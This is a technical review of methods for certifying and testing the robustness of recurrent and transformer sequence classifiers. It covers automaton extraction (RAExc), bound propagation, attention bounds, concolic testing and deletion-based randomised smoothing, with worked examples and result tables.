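Hong and colleagues implemented their learner, exact checker and validation loop in a tool called RAExc. For their 2026 evaluation, they chose 19 classification tasks, trained an LSTM and a transformer on each, and ran the loop on every network under all five costs. Of these 190 runs, 38 ended in "robust", 142 in "non-robust" and 10 in "inconclusive". A non-robust verdict does not necessarily mean that the network has a defect. Most of the tasks have correct labels that change under a very small perturbation, so even a network with no errors would receive most of these non-robust verdicts.

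### Nineteen tasks and how well the learner did

The languages L1 to L7 are modelled on the Tomita grammars, with the letters a and b encoded as two different numbers. S1 to S11 are trend patterns in numeric series. The last task is to tell the digit 1 from other digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each image reduced to a sequence of 28 numbers, the mean brightness of each row of pixels.

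The radius was 1.5 for Hamming and edit distance and 1 for the other costs. Each configuration had up to 30 minutes for learning and 60 for checking, and all runs used a single random seed.

On the 18 languages, the LSTMs reached at least 97.9% accuracy and the transformers at least 97.75%. The table shows the annealing learner's results on the same tasks.

| Task | Accuracy of the DRA (%) | Learning time (s) | States | Registers |
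|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: only a's | 100 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| L2: ab repeated | 99.95 | 20.1 | 4 | 1 |
| L3: an odd number of a's, then an even number of b's | 100 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| L4: no letter three times in a row | 99.45 | 27.9 | 4 | 2 |
| L5: starts with a, even numbers of a's and b's | 79.00 | 753.3 | 4 | 1 |
| L6: starts with a, numbers of a's and b's equal modulo 3 | 100 | 11.7 | 3 | 2 |
| L7: a's, b's, a's, b's | 100 | 335.8 | 5 | 1 |
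| S1: strictly increasing | 100 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| S2: strictly decreasing | 100 | 39.9 | 2 | 1 |
| S3: never decreasing | 100 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| S4: never increasing | 100 | 2.7 | 2 | 1 |
| S5: one peak | 100 | 353.9 | 4 | 1 |
| S6: one valley | 100 | 310.5 | 4 | 1 |
| S7: two peaks | 99.80 | 263.0 | 5 | 1 |
| S8: three peaks | 100 | 83.0 | 6 | 1 |
| S9: higher highs and higher lows | 99.90 | 543.6 | 5 | 2 |
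| S10: higher highs and lower lows | 99.60 | 504.3 | 5 | 2 |
| S11: lower highs and lower lows | 99.40 | 387.4 | 5 | 2 |
| MNIST | 95.37 | 832.1 | 4 | 1 |

L5 is the only clear failure, since both networks classify it perfectly but the best DRA is wrong on about a fifth of the test sequences. Parity is hard to learn by local search, because an automaton with one wrong transition can mislabel about half of all long sequences and so score little better than a random one. This can't be the whole explanation, since L6 also requires counting and the learner solved it in 12 seconds.

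A DRA this inaccurate will almost certainly fail validation, which allows 30 disagreements in 600 samples. L5 accounts for ten runs (two networks, each under five costs), and this matches the number of inconclusive verdicts. An inaccurate DRA can still lead to a "non-robust" verdict, because a witness only has to be confirmed on the network.

On MNIST, a DRA with four states and one register comes within about three percentage points of the networks, which reach 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy. Unlike the languages, this task has no exact definition for a DRA to match.

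Learning time tends to grow with the size of the automaton. The two-state tasks took 40 seconds or less, and the three tasks with five states and two registers took between 387 and 544 seconds. But each time comes from a single seed, so individual times are not very informative. S1 and S2 are mirror images, yet S2 took 19 times as long, and learning the six-state automaton for S8 took less than a quarter as long as learning the four-state automaton for S5.

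### Comparing the learners

The November 2025 version ran Z3, RALib and hill climbing, the predecessor of annealing, on the 18 languages.

RALib was the most accurate method when it finished. It learned 15 languages perfectly in 3 to 17 seconds each but did not finish on S9, S10 or S11 within half an hour. Z3 took up to 28 minutes on S9 and exceeded the time limit on S11. Hill climbing produced an automaton for every language in at most 126 seconds, with at least 97.56% accuracy. The accuracies for Z3 and hill climbing were measured on the sample itself, whereas the 2026 figures come from separate test data, which may partly explain why accuracy on L5 fell from 100% to 79%.

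The same version then ran the full loop with each learner, under every cost except DTW. That makes 144 runs per learner.

| Learner | Robust | Non-robust | Inconclusive | Total time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALib | 19 | 73 | 52 | 15.4 |
| Z3 | 34 | 102 | 8 | 80.3 |
| Hill climbing | 32 | 103 | 9 | 36.8 |

(The paper's text gives 104 and 8 for hill climbing, but its table lists a ninth inconclusive run, the transformer on L4 under last-letter cost.)

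In two cases the verdict depended on the learner. Under Manhattan cost, the loop with Z3 classified the LSTM for L6 and the transformer for S6 as robust, but with hill climbing it found a confirmed witness against each. Both networks are therefore fragile, and the "robust" verdicts were accurate at most for the surrogates.

### What changed between the two evaluations

The revision introduced a new learner, added MNIST and DTW, and used transformers that learn L5 and L6. The transformers used in 2025 had failed to learn either, which explains eight of the inconclusive runs in the last row of the table.

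The revision also corrected the radii. The 2025 version gives δ = 1 for every cost. With a strict neighbourhood, only the input itself lies at Hamming or edit distance less than 1, so every run under these costs would have to end in "robust". Almost none did, so the experiments must have used a larger neighbourhood than the paper describes. The revision removes the ambiguity by using a radius of 1.5.

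The faulty 2025 product construction could have produced false "robust" verdicts under edit distance. No run under edit distance returned such a verdict with any learner, so the error did not visibly affect the results.

For hill climbing, the 2025 verdicts break down by cost as follows, with the 2026 total underneath.

| Cost | Robust | Non-robust | Inconclusive | Time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
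| Last-letter | 22 | 11 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Edit | 0 | 34 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Hamming | 2 | 32 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Manhattan | 8 | 26 | 2 | 16.7 |
| All four, 2025 | 32 | 103 | 9 | 36.8 |
| All five, 2026 | 38 | 142 | 10 | |

Hong and colleagues attribute the long running times under Manhattan cost to the search over continuous values. Running time also depends on the verdict, because a run stops at its first confirmed witness, while a "robust" verdict requires a full set of 600 samples. Under this cost, robust runs took 50 minutes on average and non-robust runs took 23.

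In the 2026 experiments, the exact checker took only 2.8% of the total time, while learning took 92.0%. However, the automata in these benchmarks have at most two registers, and the checker's worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of registers.

### Flips that the target language forces

A network that classifies every sequence correctly still receives the verdict "non-robust" if the correct label changes within distance δ of at least one sample, accepted or rejected. The definitions of the 18 languages show where this happens.

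Under Hamming and edit distance, changing a single entry can change the classification in all of the languages. The entry may take any value, so one very large or very small number breaks a monotone sequence and adds or removes a turning point in the other trend patterns. In the Tomita-style languages, replacing a letter with a third number takes a word out of the language. L4 may be an exception if its rule is taken to allow other numbers, but any three consecutive letters include two equal ones, so changing the remaining letter to match them produces the forbidden triple.

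Under DTW, a flip is also unavoidable in all 18 languages. Repeating an entry adds nothing to the distance, but it breaks strict monotonicity in S1 and S2, breaks the pattern or changes the count in L2, L3, L5 and L6, and eventually produces a triple in L4. Repetition never changes the label in L1, L7, S3 and S4, but a slightly altered entry does. For a series with peaks, replacing a peak p with p, p − 0.01, p is enough to flip the label, because it adds a peak of the same height as the one before it, at a distance of 0.01. The same dip on a falling stretch gives S6 a second valley.

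For the Tomita-style languages, a small change to the last letter can also flip a word's classification under both the last-letter and Manhattan distances. If a is 1, then 1.01 is not a letter, so changing the last a to 1.01 takes the word out of L1. If L4 allows other numbers, changing the last letter in this way makes a rejected word acceptable when its only triple is at the end.

For the remaining cases, the trend patterns under last-letter and Manhattan cost, the robustness verdict depends on the data. A correct classifier for S1 is robust under Manhattan cost at an accepted sample only if all neighbouring entries differ by at least 1.

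| Languages | Hamming and edit | DTW | Last-letter and Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L7 | flip | flip, at a small positive cost | flip |
| L2 to L6 | flip | flip at cost 0 | flip |
| S1, S2 | flip | flip at cost 0 | depends on the samples |
| S3 to S11 | flip | flip, at cost 0 or arbitrarily close to it | depends on the samples |

Perfect classifiers would therefore fail in at least 136 of the 180 runs on languages: 108 under Hamming, edit and DTW, and 28 on the Tomita-style languages under the other two costs. RAExc reported 142 non-robust runs, a count that includes any on MNIST. Perfect classifiers would produce roughly the same total, so it is not evidence that LSTMs or transformers are fragile.

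Of the 103 non-robust verdicts with hill climbing in the 2025 results, 89 fall in cells where the target forces a flip. The other 14 all concern trend patterns under Manhattan cost. Four of these are for S3 and S4, where two neighbouring entries are equal, so lowering or raising one of them by any amount breaks the order and changes the correct label.

S3 and S4 were found robust under last-letter cost, which is possible with a correct surrogate only if no accepted sample ends in two equal entries. The "robust" verdicts for S1 likewise suggest that neighbouring values in the samples were at least 1 apart. If the values had been closer together, the same networks could have been found non-robust at the same radius.

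The 2026 DTW results are consistent with this. Of the witnesses, 36 differ in length from the input, and 26 have cost 0. A verifier that only considers sequences of the original length could not have returned any of the 36, which is an advantage of the method. But a cost of 0 usually means that the witness repeats entries, and for most of these languages a correct classifier has to be sensitive to such repetition.

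### Errors behind a constant label

Forced flips also cast doubt on "robust" verdicts. In 2025, all six runs on L3 under Hamming distance, covering both networks and all three learners, ended in "robust". But every single substitution takes an accepted word out of L3. Accepted words have an odd number of a's, so exchanging one letter for the other makes the count even, and L3 does not allow a third number. A correct surrogate would therefore have a witness at every accepted sample.

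Either the surrogates accept words that do not belong to L3, or the checker missed the witnesses. In the first case, the label stays constant where it should change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such failures invariance-based adversarial examples, as opposed to perturbation-based ones. Its test case is a classifier that must separate two concentric spheres but ignores some coordinates. Searching for unwanted label changes finds errors only on the outer sphere, while searching for labels that wrongly stay constant finds errors only on the inner one. RAExc searches only for unwanted label changes.

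The 1,837 spurious witnesses of the 2026 runs need the same caution. They outnumber the confirmed ones by about 13 to 1, which shows how often an extracted automaton is fragile where its network is not. However, a witness counts as spurious whenever the network keeps its label, even if that label is wrong. For the task "never decreasing", a correct DRA accepts 1, 4, 4 and rejects 1, 4, 3.99. A network computes a continuous score, which barely changes when the last 4 becomes 3.99, so it may well accept both sequences. If it does, the loop records a spurious witness and gives the learner the wrong label as a training example. No DRA can learn a general tolerance for small decreases, because its guards cannot subtract.

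For 18 of the 19 tasks, the language's definition gives the true label of every sequence, which the exact-in-the-ball risk requires. Checking each witness against this definition would show whether the network was right to change the label. For spurious witnesses, the same check would show whether the surrogate or the network was wrong.

Wang and colleagues, who already made this comparison on the original Tomita grammars, also measured how far strings of a given length are from the other label, averaging over the two classes. For the grammars behind L5 and L6, the average is exactly 1.00 at every length they list, from 8 to 14. Every string is one edit away from a string with the other label, and any single edit of an accepted string changes its label, so robustness to one edit is not a sensible requirement for accepted strings in these languages.

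For the grammar "only 1s" at length 14, the one accepted string is a single edit from rejection, while the rejected strings are on average about seven edits from acceptance. The verdict depends on the smaller distance because the validation loop needs only one fragile sample, so the average of 4.00 is misleadingly high.

### Larger networks and other verifiers

The networks in these experiments are small. The 2025 networks had two to four recurrent layers with 64 to 256 units each, or two to six transformer layers of width 64 to 128, and were trained on 100,000 sequences of at most 50 entries. Nearly all the tasks can be described exactly by a small DRA, which favours a method that looks for one. MNIST is the only exception, and reducing each image to row means discards most of it. The results do not show whether a compact DRA could reach 95% agreement with a network for heartbeats, machine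 logs or text.

Hong and colleagues also did not compare RAExc with a verifier that analyses the network directly. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026), which shares an author with the RAExc paper, presents such a verifier and tests it on simple recurrent networks that classify MNIST pen strokes and CIFAR10 images cut into sequences. This verifier needs the network's weights, keeps the sequence length fixed and limits the change at each time step separately. A fair comparison would need a neighbourhood that both tools can handle. Last-letter cost is a natural candidate because only one entry changes. The comparison would show how many of the networks that RAExc reports as robust are in fact robust at the sampled inputs.

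## Bounding a neural network's output over inputs of fixed length

With white-box access, a verifier can analyse the network itself instead of a surrogate, whose robustness does not prove that the network is robust. The verifier computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on a ball of inputs around v. If the original label has the highest score everywhere in this set, the network is robust on the ball. The set usually also contains outputs that no input in the ball produces, so such a verifier is sound but not complete.

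Most of these methods fix the sequence's length and let each entry change by at most ε. The resulting ball around v contains every sequence within Manhattan distance ε of v, so a certificate for the ball also proves robustness up to δ = ε under Manhattan and last-letter cost.

### Intervals and linear bounds

*Interval bound propagation* stores a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Consider the computation

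h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ − h₁, y = h₂ + h₁,

where each input may deviate by ±0.1. The interval for h₁ has width 0.2. Subtracting it from x₂ gives h₂ a width of 0.4, and adding h₁ again gives y a width of 0.6. But y always equals x₂, so its true width is 0.2. The intervals do not record that h₂ falls by exactly as much as h₁ rises.

A verifier avoids this error if it stores each value as a linear expression in the inputs. Then h₂ is x₂ − x₁, and adding x₁ leaves x₂. Activation functions such as ReLU are not linear, so the verifier encloses them between two lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1.

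Verifiers such as CROWN work backwards from an output score, replacing each activation with its linear upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until they have a linear bound b + Σ cᵢxᵢ in the inputs. The maximum of this bound over the L∞ ball of radius ε around v is its value at v plus ε · Σ|cᵢ|. For a Manhattan ball of radius δ, the second term becomes δ · maxᵢ|cᵢ|.

### Splitting and star sets

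Linear bounds still lose precision when several activations interact. Let y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 1.5. Bounding each ReLU with a line gives 0.75 at best, using the upper line 0.75(x + 1) for the first ReLU and the lower line 0.375x for the second.

Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the error. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are linear and y = 0.5 − x. For x ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0, and the upper line for the first gives y ≤ 0.5. If the verifier splits every neuron whose input can have either sign, it gets an exact answer, but k such neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases, or about a billion for k = 30.

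*Star sets* can represent these cases. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) defines a star by a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. The star contains all points c + Σ αᵢvᵢ whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. A linear layer transforms the centre and the basis vectors and leaves the constraints unchanged. A ReLU whose input can take either sign splits the star in two and adds one constraint to each part.

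Stars are therefore exact for ReLU networks, but not for an LSTM, whose gates multiply values. For example, (2 + α)(3 + β) = 6 + 3α + 2β + αβ, where αβ is not linear. Pal and Johnson's product rule multiplies the centres but leaves the basis vectors unscaled and drops the nonlinear term, so the robustness rates they report for LSTM audio classifiers are not proven.

### How errors grow in recurrent networks

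A recurrent network feeds its state back into the same calculation at every step, so an overestimate at one step can enlarge the next one. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which the state is a point in the plane. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by a factor of 0.85 and adds an input of at most ε/2 to each coordinate. The state never gets more than 4.7ε from the origin. However, an upright box around a rotated box has to be larger, and this outweighs the shrinking, so the half-width of the box grows to 93ε after 20 steps and about 22,700ε after 50.

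Disks don't grow when they rotate, and in this example their radius stays below 4.7ε. Xie and Alanwar also compared the two shapes on trained networks with rotating states. Boxes overestimated the networks' sensitivity by a factor of about 10⁶⁵, and disks by a factor of 5,000 to 6,000.

In LSTMs and GRUs, which are gated recurrent networks, intervals fail quickly even when the network itself damps perturbations. Xie and Alanwar perturbed a single token and measured the largest certified radius. For a token 16 steps before the last position, where the network gives its answer, the median radius was at most 0.012% of the median for the token right before the last position. At 128 steps or more, intervals certified nothing. In the state-space model Mamba, the certified radius instead grew with distance as the token's influence faded, because Mamba multiplies each state value by a number between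 0 and 1, without rotations or sign changes.

Research on verifiers for recurrent networks has mostly aimed to tighten the linear bounds. POPQORN (2019) was the first to carry such bounds back through all time steps. Cert-RNN (2021) improved them by using tangents to the activation functions and handling products case by case. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes both tools and presents a new one, DeepPrism.

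The difficult part of an LSTM to bound is a product such as σ(x)·tanh(y), which forms a curved surface over the rectangle of possible x and y. A verifier needs one plane above the surface and one below. Prover, a tool from 2021, chooses each plane to minimise its average vertical distance from the surface. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle and a measure of how steeply they tilt. The average height of a plane over a rectangle is its height at the centre, so the first term is nearly the same as Prover's objective, but the penalty on tilt is new.

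On MNIST images cut into four frames, with a perturbation of 0.012, this raised the share of verified inputs from 45% to 83% with one LSTM layer and from 25% to 59% with three. On spoken digits, the share at the largest perturbation rose only from 70% to 72%. The advantage nearly disappeared when both tools divided the rectangle into smaller parts and combined several planes. Finer divisions helped much more. At a perturbation of 0.020, DeepPrism verified 18% of the images with two triangles and 64% with 16 rectangles, though the latter took about two and a half times as long.

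In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz looked for an *invariant*, a set of states that the network never leaves, instead of unrolling the network step by step. For the update h := 0.5h + x with |x| ≤ 0.1, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is invariant, because 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. According to Pal and Johnson, the method then verifies a feedforward network that over-approximates the recurrent one.

### Choosing which neurons and time steps to split

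Splitting takes a lot of computation in a recurrent network, because a network with 64 neurons and 32 time steps has 2,048 places to split. Lin and Hong limit the number of splits and choose them by their likely effect on the result.

1. Compute linear bounds as in POPQORN. If the lower bound for the original label exceeds the upper bounds for all other labels, certify the input.
2. Otherwise, list every neuron and time step at which the activation's input can have either sign.
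3. Rank them by *SHAP*, a score that estimates how much each one contributes to the score of the original label, and keep the top five.
4. Sort these five by time, and split the earliest that still needs it.
5. Recompute the bounds for all later time steps in both branches. Certify the input if both branches succeed, and otherwise split the next neuron.

The method splits neurons at early steps first because an error at an early step affects every step after it. In Lin and Hong's example, the lower bound for the original label is 0.18 and the highest upper bound for another label is 0.21, so the first attempt fails. Neuron 2 at step 1 and neuron 4 at step 2 could each be positive or negative. Splitting neuron 2 changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. Verification succeeds in both branches, so neuron 4 needs no split. The method uses SHAP only to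 rank neurons for splitting, so a poor ranking can lead to unnecessary splits but cannot cause a false certificate.

Zero is not a special point for tanh or the sigmoid function, so in their LSTM tests Lin and Hong choose the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines.

They tested the first 50 inputs of each data set, allowing a change of Euclidean size at most ε at each time step. They raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed, then tried up to 31 splits at that ε. The table adds up their results over network sizes and activation functions, leaving out the widest CIFAR10 networks.

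| Data and network | Time steps | First method failed | Splitting succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, simple recurrent | 8 | 290 | 182 (63%) |
| | 12 | 297 | 138 (46%) |
| | 24 | 300 | 92 (31%) |
| | 32 | 300 | 77 (26%) |
| MNIST pen strokes, simple recurrent | 30 | 400 | 119 (30%) |
| | 35 | 400 | 78 (20%) |
| | 40 | 400 | 66 (17%) |
| | 45 | 400 | 57 (14%) |
| MNIST, LSTM | 1 | 127 | 70 (55%) |
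| | 2 | 176 | 112 (64%) |
| | 4 | 200 | 89 (45%) |
| | 7 | 200 | 42 (21%) |

The success rate falls for longer sequences because the same number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. A success means the certified radius grew by at least one step of 0.001, so the table does not show how much splitting helps.

### Bounding attention

In a transformer, attention computes a score for every pair of positions by multiplying a vector from one position with a vector from the other. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output at each position is a weighted average over all positions. When the input changes, both vectors in each product change. Each weight also depends on all the scores in its row, and each output depends on the whole sequence.

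Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first verifier for this architecture. They bound each product xy by planes. If lₓ and l_y are the lower limits of x and y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

A similar argument with the upper limit of y gives a plane above the product. Shi and colleagues compute the bounds for attention in a forward pass, which reduces the computation needed for the backward calculation by a factor proportional to the sequence length.

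The product xy has two equally valid bounding planes on each side. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the planes x − y + 1 and y − x + 1 are both upper bounds. At x = 1 and y = −1, where the product is −1, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. At x = −1 and y = 1, the values are swapped. Shi and colleagues always use the same plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of the two. Its tool, BuFFeT, either picks one of the planes by a simple rule or adjusts the weight for each product by gradient descent until certification succeeds.

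Liu, Zhang and Zhao compared BuFFeT with the earlier method on ten sentiment classifiers, perturbing the vector of one word at a time. For one-layer models, the certified radii were about the same. For six-layer models, BuFFeT's radii were up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's with gradient descent, and up to 1.8 times as large with the simple rule. On movie reviews, the average time for six-layer models rose from 11 seconds to 13 with the simple rule and to 974 with gradient descent.

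Softmax is the other source of error. Suppose a verifier knows an interval for each score and needs the smallest possible value of Σ cⱼaⱼ, where the aⱼ are the softmax weights and the cⱼ are fixed. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that, with the positions sorted by increasing cⱼ, the minimum occurs when the first m positions have their highest scores and the others have their lowest, for some m. The verifier can therefore find the minimum by trying every m from 0 to the number of positions.

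For example, let c = (0, 1, 4), and let the exponential of each score lie between 1 and 2.

| m | Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 1.2. If we bound the weights separately, each can be as low as 0.2, and we get a lower bound of only 0.2 + 4 · 0.2 = 1.

Replacing CROWN's softmax bound with this calculation raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8% in distinguishing the digits 0 and 1, with 16 image patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. In two comparisons with a splitting method that was allowed 600 seconds per input, the verifier certified more inputs and took less than 0.1 seconds for each.

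No method can improve on this minimum using only the score intervals. It would also need information that the intervals discard, for instance that two scores cannot both be high for the same input. These experiments used networks with a single attention block, and the largest models in the BuFFeT tests had six layers, so neither set of tests shows much about how such bounds would perform on large language models.

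### Replacing words by synonyms

Word substitutions don't change a sentence's length, so a fixed-length verifier can handle them. For each position, the verifier computes the smallest box containing the embeddings of the original word and its permitted synonyms. One pass of interval bound propagation then covers every combination of substitutions, even though a 100-word text with eight synonyms per word has 9¹⁰⁰ variants, or about 10⁹⁵.

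The box also contains many points that are not embeddings of any permitted word, which can make the bounds useless. Xie and Alanwar certified none of the predictions of their ordinarily trained film-review classifiers under such substitutions. Attacks showed that the true robust accuracy was at most about 50%, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Including the interval bounds in the training objective helps considerably. With one such method, small recurrent networks reached 83.7% accuracy and had certificates for about 75% of the documents.

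Other work reports the *maximal safe radius*, the largest ε for which the label stays constant on a ball of radius ε around the embedded sentence. A verifier gives a lower bound on this radius by repeating its calculation for different values of ε, and an attack gives an upper bound. The radius is difficult to interpret because it depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we multiply all embeddings by 10 and divide the input weights of a recurrent network by 10, every sentence keeps its label, but the safe radius becomes ten times as large.

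The embedding gap described earlier also makes it unclear which sentences the ball contains. Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge this problem and suggest combining their verifier with the method from *NLP Verification*.

### Searching for witnesses with a solver

*Concolic testing* combines concrete and symbolic execution to look for a witness. It runs the network on an ordinary input and records the result of every comparison, such as which attention score is largest. It then uses a solver to find an input that changes one of these results, runs the network on that input, and repeats the process until the label changes.

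In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied concolic testing to three transformers and two image networks. They used SHAP scores to decide which comparison to reverse first. The solver cannot handle the exponential function, so the tester replaces the function's arguments with concrete numbers. The tester then runs the original network on every candidate to rule out false witnesses.

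The concolic tester could change one coordinate of a CIFAR10 image and had 900 seconds per case. It flipped the label in 300 of 500 cases, while an evolutionary search that used only the network's outputs succeeded in 75. However, the evolutionary search also succeeded in 11 cases where the concolic tester failed, so a failed search does not prove robustness. For images with 256 levels per coordinate, exhaustive testing would settle the question, because only 783,360 other images differ from a given one in a single coordinate.

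### Witnesses of other lengths

Under Hamming, Manhattan and last-letter cost, every witness has the same length as the input. One argument for the automaton approach, that fixed-length verifiers miss longer or shorter witnesses, therefore does not apply to these distances.

Only finitely many lengths are possible within a given edit distance, so we can check each one separately. An *edit pattern* specifies which entries to delete or replace and where to insert new ones, but leaves the new values open. All sequences with the same pattern have the same length, so a fixed-length verifier can check them together. A sequence of 50 entries has 50 patterns for one replacement, 50 for one deletion and 51 for one insertion. In general, n entries and k edits give roughly (3n)ᵏ/k! patterns. The table assumes one second per pattern, which is between the times Shi and colleagues' method took for one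 and six layers.

| Edits | Patterns for 50 entries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 11,276 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 555,276 | 6 days |

Checking one edit is therefore practical, and Hong and colleagues used this radius for RAExc. But a new entry in a numeric sequence can be arbitrarily large, so the verifier also needs a limit on the values, such as the range of a sensor. In text, the new entry can be any token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, one edit to a 50-token text gives about 3 million variants, which a computer can test individually, but two edits give about 5 trillion.

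Under DTW, even two sequences of the same length can be at distance 0 and have very different entries. The sequences 1, 1, 4 and 1, 4, 4 have DTW distance 0, but their second entries differ by 3, so a small ball around the first does not contain the second. To cover all sequences of the same length within a given DTW distance, the verifier would have to consider each warping path separately, and two sequences of length 10 have 1,462,563 of them. If the network accepts at most 512 entries, the number of lengths is finite, but there are far too many paths to check.

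Checking a recurrent network one input length at a time never ends if length is unlimited, but invariants can cover some infinite families of inputs. Xie and Alanwar construct a set that contains the network's state after any number of copies of a passage, then verify the network on the document that follows. For one repeated neutral token, they certified that no number of copies would change the label on 85.5% of the documents for Mamba and 75.7% for another recurrent model. They certified no documents when the preceding text could contain any mixture of eight tokens.

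If the repeated token is the first token of the document, such a certificate covers the part of a DTW neighbourhood made up of sequences that differ from the original only by repeating its first entry. A complete certificate would also have to cover repetitions of every other entry and small changes to the repeated values.

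## Certificates for networks when the input may change length

A fixed-length verifier has to check every edit pattern separately, which takes days for three edits to a sequence of 50 entries. Two other kinds of certificate cover all patterns at once. *Randomised smoothing* takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input, while a *Lipschitz bound* limits how much a single edit can change the network's scores.

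### Voting over shortened copies

Randomised smoothing builds a *smoothed classifier* from an existing network, called the *base classifier*. The base classifier labels many noisy copies of an input, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. For images, the noise usually changes the pixel values. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes each entry of a sequence independently with probability p.

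These deletions also protect against insertions and substitutions. Let c be the longest common subsequence of the input v and a perturbed sequence w, which is the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both. For example, if v = (1, 4, 6) and w = (1, 4, 1000), then c = (1, 4). Suppose v has s entries outside c and w has t. With probability pˢ, the random deletions remove all s entries from v and leave a randomly shortened copy of c. With probability pᵗ, they do the same to w. In these cases, the shortened copies of v and w have the same distribution, so the base classifier's outputs do too.

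Let μ(v) be the probability that the base classifier gives label y to a random copy of v, and let m be the same probability for c. In the worst case, the base classifier answers y on all the other copies of v and on none of the other copies of w. Hence

μ(v) ≤ pˢm + 1 − pˢ and μ(w) ≥ pᵗm,

and eliminating m gives

μ(w) ≥ p^(t−s) · (μ(v) − 1 + pˢ).

The label y keeps its majority as long as this bound stays above one half. The last column shows how many edits of each kind this allows for p = 0.9 and μ(v) = 0.95.

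| r edits to v | s | t | Lower bound on μ(w) | Largest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 0 | r | pʳ · μ(v) | 6 |
| Deletions | r | 0 | 1 − (1 − μ(v)) / pʳ | 21 |
| Substitutions | r | r | μ(v) − 1 + pʳ | 5 |

Substitutions give the lowest bound, and Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of r edits is worse. The certified radius under edit distance is therefore

r = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ(v)) / log p ⌋.

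In the example, log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so no five edits change the majority label.

Even if μ(v) = 1, the radius cannot exceed log(1/2) / log p, which allows six edits at p = 0.9. The certificate is therefore incomplete, since a base classifier that gives every sequence the same label is robust at every radius, yet this method certifies it for only six edits.

Huang and colleagues assume a finite alphabet, but the proof depends only on whether two entries are equal, so it also holds for sequences of rational numbers. Unlike a fixed-length verifier, it needs no limit on the size of a new value.

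A sequence of n entries has 2ⁿ possible deletions, too many to compute μ(v) exactly, so the program estimates it from random copies. One batch determines the label, and a second, independent batch gives a lower confidence bound on μ(v). If this bound is below one half, the program abstains. Otherwise it issues a certificate. The probability that the confidence bound is wrong is at most α. For example, if α = 0.001 and all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993. At p = 0.995, this gives a radius of 135, close to the maximum of 138.

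### How smoothing changes the classifier

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which may behave very differently from the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier is "strictly increasing" and p = 0.9. Every shortened copy of 1, 4, 6 is still increasing, so μ(v) = 1 and the radius is 6. But the smoothed classifier also accepts 6, 4, 1, because 97% of its copies have at most one entry left and so cannot be out of order, counting an empty copy as accepted. The certificate is correct, but it applies to a classifier that accepts every sequence of up to 16 entries, regardless of order.

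Long inputs with redundant information are harmed less. Huang and colleagues tested their method on MalConv, a network that reads a Windows program byte by byte and labels it malicious or benign. They trained the network on shortened files. Without smoothing, its accuracy on the Sleipnir2 data set was 98.9%. The formula with μ(v) = 1 gives the last column of the table.

| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Maximum radius (bytes) |
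|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median is at or near the maximum in every row. For at least half of the files, nearly all the copies got the same label, so the deletion rate almost entirely determined the radius. A radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of the file size, which implies files of roughly 250,000 bytes. At a rate of 99.5%, the network reads about 1,250 of these bytes. On a second data set, VTFeed, smoothing reduced accuracy much more, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a rate of 99%.

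At the 99.5% rate, the smoothed detector was correct and certified for 128 byte edits on 91% of the Sleipnir2 files. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran malware-detection rules used in industry on a sample of the VTFeed files and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.
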